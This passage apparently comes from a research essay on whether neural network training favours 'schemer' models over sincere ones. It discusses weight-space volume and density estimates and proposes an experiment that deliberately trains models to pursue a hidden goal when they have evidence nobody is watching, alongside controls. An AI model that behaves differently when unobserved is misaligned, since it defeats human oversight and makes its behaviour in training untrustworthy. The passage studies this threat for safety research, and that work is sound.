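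A large volume therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour. It shows that a network's weights don't have to be very precise for it to fit the training data. If the training data don't distinguish sincere models from schemers, the larger volume could belong to either. Scherlis and Belrose hope that their method will eventually help to detect scheming. The result with poisoned networks gives some support to this hope, but those networks had to contain extra information about which images to get wrong, whereas Hubinger expects a schemer to need almost no extra information.

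### What nobody has measured about scheming

Nobody has measured how much of a large model's weight space schemers occupy and how much sincere models occupy. The estimates above would not settle this even if they were exact, because each covers only the region around one network. If the region around a typical schemer were a thousandth the size of the region around a typical sincere model, but schemers had a million times as many separate regions, schemers would still fill a thousand times as much of the space.

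Volume is also only part of what determines the outcome of training. Scherlis and Belrose split the odds between two kinds of network, A and B, into two factors:

P(A) / P(B) = (volume of A / volume of B) × (density in A / density in B)

Here "volume" means probability under the starting distribution, and "density" means the average factor by which training has multiplied that probability within the region. Before training, density is 1. If sincere models had 1,000 times the volume of schemers, but schemers had 10,000 times the density of sincere models after training, a schemer would be ten times as likely as a sincere model.

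A more basic difficulty is telling which networks are schemers. Mingard and colleagues could treat two networks as the same if they gave the same answers on 100 images, but a schemer and a sincere model might agree on every ordinary test. Networks with equally good answers can also differ in other ways. In *The Grokked Illusion* (2026), researchers took networks that all performed well on a kind of arithmetic and made them memorize noisy new data. The randomly sampled networks kept about 95 percent accuracy on the original task, while those trained with a common variant of SGD fell to about 75 percent.

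Finally, reinforcement learning on a pretrained language model starts from one particular network, not from a random draw. The chance that training reaches a region of schemers therefore depends on where that region lies relative to the starting network, not only on its size. One could instead sample from a distribution around the pretrained weights, but one would have to choose its width, and training doesn't move weights equally in all directions.

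### An experiment with pairs of models

Researchers could narrow this gap by training pairs of models that behave alike in training but have different goals. They would start from one small pretrained language model and train both members of each pair on the same tasks. One would learn to do the tasks in all circumstances, while the other would learn to do them equally well but pursue a hidden goal when it had good evidence that nobody was watching. This evidence would have to vary, since a model that reacts to one fixed phrase may have memorized the phrase without learning a goal.

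The researchers should also train a third model to follow a harmless rule of the same form, such as answering in French when nobody seems to be watching. Without this comparison, a smaller volume for the schemer might only mean that any behaviour with an exception takes more information to specify. They would repeat the experiment with perhaps 20 hidden goals and several random seeds for each, and keep only groups whose models earned the same reward.

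The researchers would next estimate the volume around each model, using both ordinary tasks and situations that bring out the hidden goal. With ordinary tasks alone, the region around a sincere model could include schemers. They should also repeat the estimate with probability spread more and less widely around the pretrained weights, to see whether the comparison changes. It would help to adjust only about 5,000 added weights and leave the rest fixed. A direction that is 1 percent longer would then count about 10²² times as much as the others, which is still a lot but far less than 10⁴³²¹. Pakman and colleagues estimated the total volume of networks that generalize, and with so few weights the researchers might be able to do the same for schemers, instead of estimating only the volume around the models they had made.

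The most informative part would be to train all the models further on the ordinary tasks, with no reward for either goal, and see which ones change. This would measure which way training pushes unrewarded goals. Suppose that in every 1,000 steps 10 percent of the schemers become sincere and 1 percent of the sincere models become schemers. If these rates stay constant, the share of schemers will settle at about 9 percent, whatever it was at the start.

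The experiment would need many models, because the slower rate matters as much as the faster one. If none of 100 sincere models became a schemer in 1,000 steps, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent, and the long-run share of schemers as high as 23 percent. Hidden goals that researchers train into a model directly may be more or less stable than goals that arise during training, so the rates would be better evidence if they were similar across several methods of instilling the goals.
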